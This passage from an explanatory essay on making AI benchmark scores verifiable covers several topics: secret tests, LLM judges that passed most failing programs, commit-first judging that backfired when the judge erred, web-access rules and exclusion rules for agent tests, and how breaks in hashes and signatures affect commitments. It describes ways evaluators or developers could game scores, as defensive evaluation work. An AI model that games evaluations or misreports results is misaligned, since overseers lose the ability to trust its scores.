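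Secrecy also keeps out critics who might find a test's faults for free. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites an audit called BenchJack that found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. Such an audit needs access to the test, so an evaluator would have to invite reviewers and trust them with the secret benchmark.

A valid result can also have an unexpected cause. In one of Chettupalli and Dingari's live studies, the registry tested a placebo, which gave general advice on news writing but included none of the rules the grader checked. It passed with both models they tried. Chettupalli and Dingari think the text cued newspaper conventions the models had already learned. The exam correctly showed that the text raised the pass rate, but couldn't show why.

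When answers are essays or programs, evaluators often have another language model judge them, and that model can make errors. Committing to the judge's prompt and settings stops the evaluator from choosing a more lenient judge later. But if the judge is a closed model accessed through an interface, the evaluator can commit only to the model's name and has to trust the provider not to change the model.

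Gozel tested a defence in which the judge solves the task before it sees the candidate's answer, then accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. The judge "commits" only by writing its answer first, without any cryptography. In the experiment, one model repeatedly wrote short programs and a selection process kept those that scored best. On one task, Claude Opus 4.8 as an ordinary judge gave high marks to 90 of 96 programs that failed hidden tests, and to 93 of 96 in a second run. When it had to solve the task first, both figures fell to zero.

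On another task, the defence increased the number of faulty programs with high marks from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other, because the judge's own solution was wrong. An evaluator could publish hashes to prove that the judge answered first, and every hash would match even if the judge gave high marks to programs that shared its mistake.

These results come from four small programming tasks, two of which showed no problem under either method. They still suggest having the judge take the test first, as a precaution, and checking its answers against the key or a hidden set of checks. This cost Gozel at most 15 pence per judge. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the first task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one of three, so an evaluator can't assume that the stronger model is the better judge.

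Many agent tests let the model search the web. According to Gozel, Cursor found that restricting what agents could look up changed scores on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, by up to 20.7 points, and the size of the change varied widely between models. An evaluator therefore has to commit to the rules on web access along with the tasks.

An evaluator can't commit to the live web, because pages change and sites may block the agent. A saved collection of pages solves this, but the test then measures how well the agent searches that collection. The evaluator could instead let the agent use the live web and record every request and reply. Readers could then check what the agent saw, but nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions, and a developer could have planted a useful page in advance. Live access also weakens the secrecy an enclave provides, since the agent's search terms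 may reveal the question.

Agent tests also break more often than question-and-answer tests. When Chettupalli and Dingari ran 87 public agent tasks, they could score only 29 because of failures in the surrounding software. An evaluator that decides after the run which failures to exclude can change the result considerably. It should commit beforehand to an exclusion rule that doesn't depend on whether the model was doing well.

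A verified score does not show which model customers are using. An enclave's signed record or a zero-knowledge proof can link a customer's answer to the audited weights. But the product may still behave differently if the developer changes the instructions it gives the model, the tools it offers or the amount of reasoning it allows, so the commitment should cover those too. Two of the nine schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed keep checking the model's fairness while it is in use.

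A verified score applies only to the model version that was tested. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a registry that tested a useless skill on an improved model and compared the results with a stored run of the earlier version. Every decision rule they tried accepted the skill at least 65% of the time, and the worst accepted it 99% of the time, even though both sets of results would have passed an authenticity check. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to run both versions under the same conditions at about the same time.

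### When the cryptography ages

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

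*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies had warned three days earlier that the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the National Security Agency did not specify which ones. Nobody without the details can therefore say whether the discoveries matter for verified scores. But what each tool depends on is public.

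| Tool | What has to remain true |
|---|---|
| Salted hash commitment | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and the hash reveals nothing about a secret, well-salted input |
| Attestation signatures from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA | Nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem on the elliptic curves they use. AMD's certificates also use RSA, which requires that nobody can factor very large numbers |
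| Short proofs based on elliptic curves, such as those from South and colleagues' toolkit | Discrete logarithms and related problems on those curves stay hard, and at least one contributor to the set-up deleted its secret value |
| Proofs based on hashes, such as FlashProve and Sable | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and the hash gives unpredictable challenges. Some systems of this type also rely on unproven conjectures about error-correcting codes |

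If one of these assumptions fails, the harm depends on whether the tool was protecting a secret or supporting a claim, as it does when an enclave is broken. Someone who recorded the encrypted weights on their way to an enclave could read them once the encryption breaks, even years later. This is less of a risk for an evaluator's questions, which may be public or out of date by then.

A hash commitment can remain good evidence after someone learns to produce collisions, meaning two inputs with the same digest, if the date of the commitment is secure. To cheat, the evaluator would normally have to find two tests with the same digest before publishing it. A method discovered ten years later doesn't help the evaluator unless it can also find a test that matches an existing digest, which is usually much harder. Researchers could produce collisions for MD5, an older hash function, in 2004, but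 for years afterwards nobody could feasibly find a second file to match a given MD5 digest.

Signatures are more fragile, because anyone who can forge one can also backdate it. A signed score remains credible if an independent log recorded it before forgery became possible. That moment is hard to identify, since Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses they found have always existed and that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

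Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness by the ability to change algorithms rather than by confidence in any one of them. Newer methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected.

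Evaluators can prepare for a hash function being broken with little extra work. They can publish two salted digests of the same test, made with unrelated hash functions, so that changing the test undetected would require a collision that works for both. Each digest needs its own salt, because otherwise a weakness in either function could expose the contents. Evaluators can also log old records again under a newer algorithm before the old one is broken.

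K-Veritas, which signs its records with a form of RSA, could switch to another signature method through a software update. An evaluator can't do the same for an enclave, because only the manufacturer can change how its chips sign their reports. The evaluator can, however, ask for a hash-based proof of the score alongside the chip's signature, so that a forger would have to defeat both.
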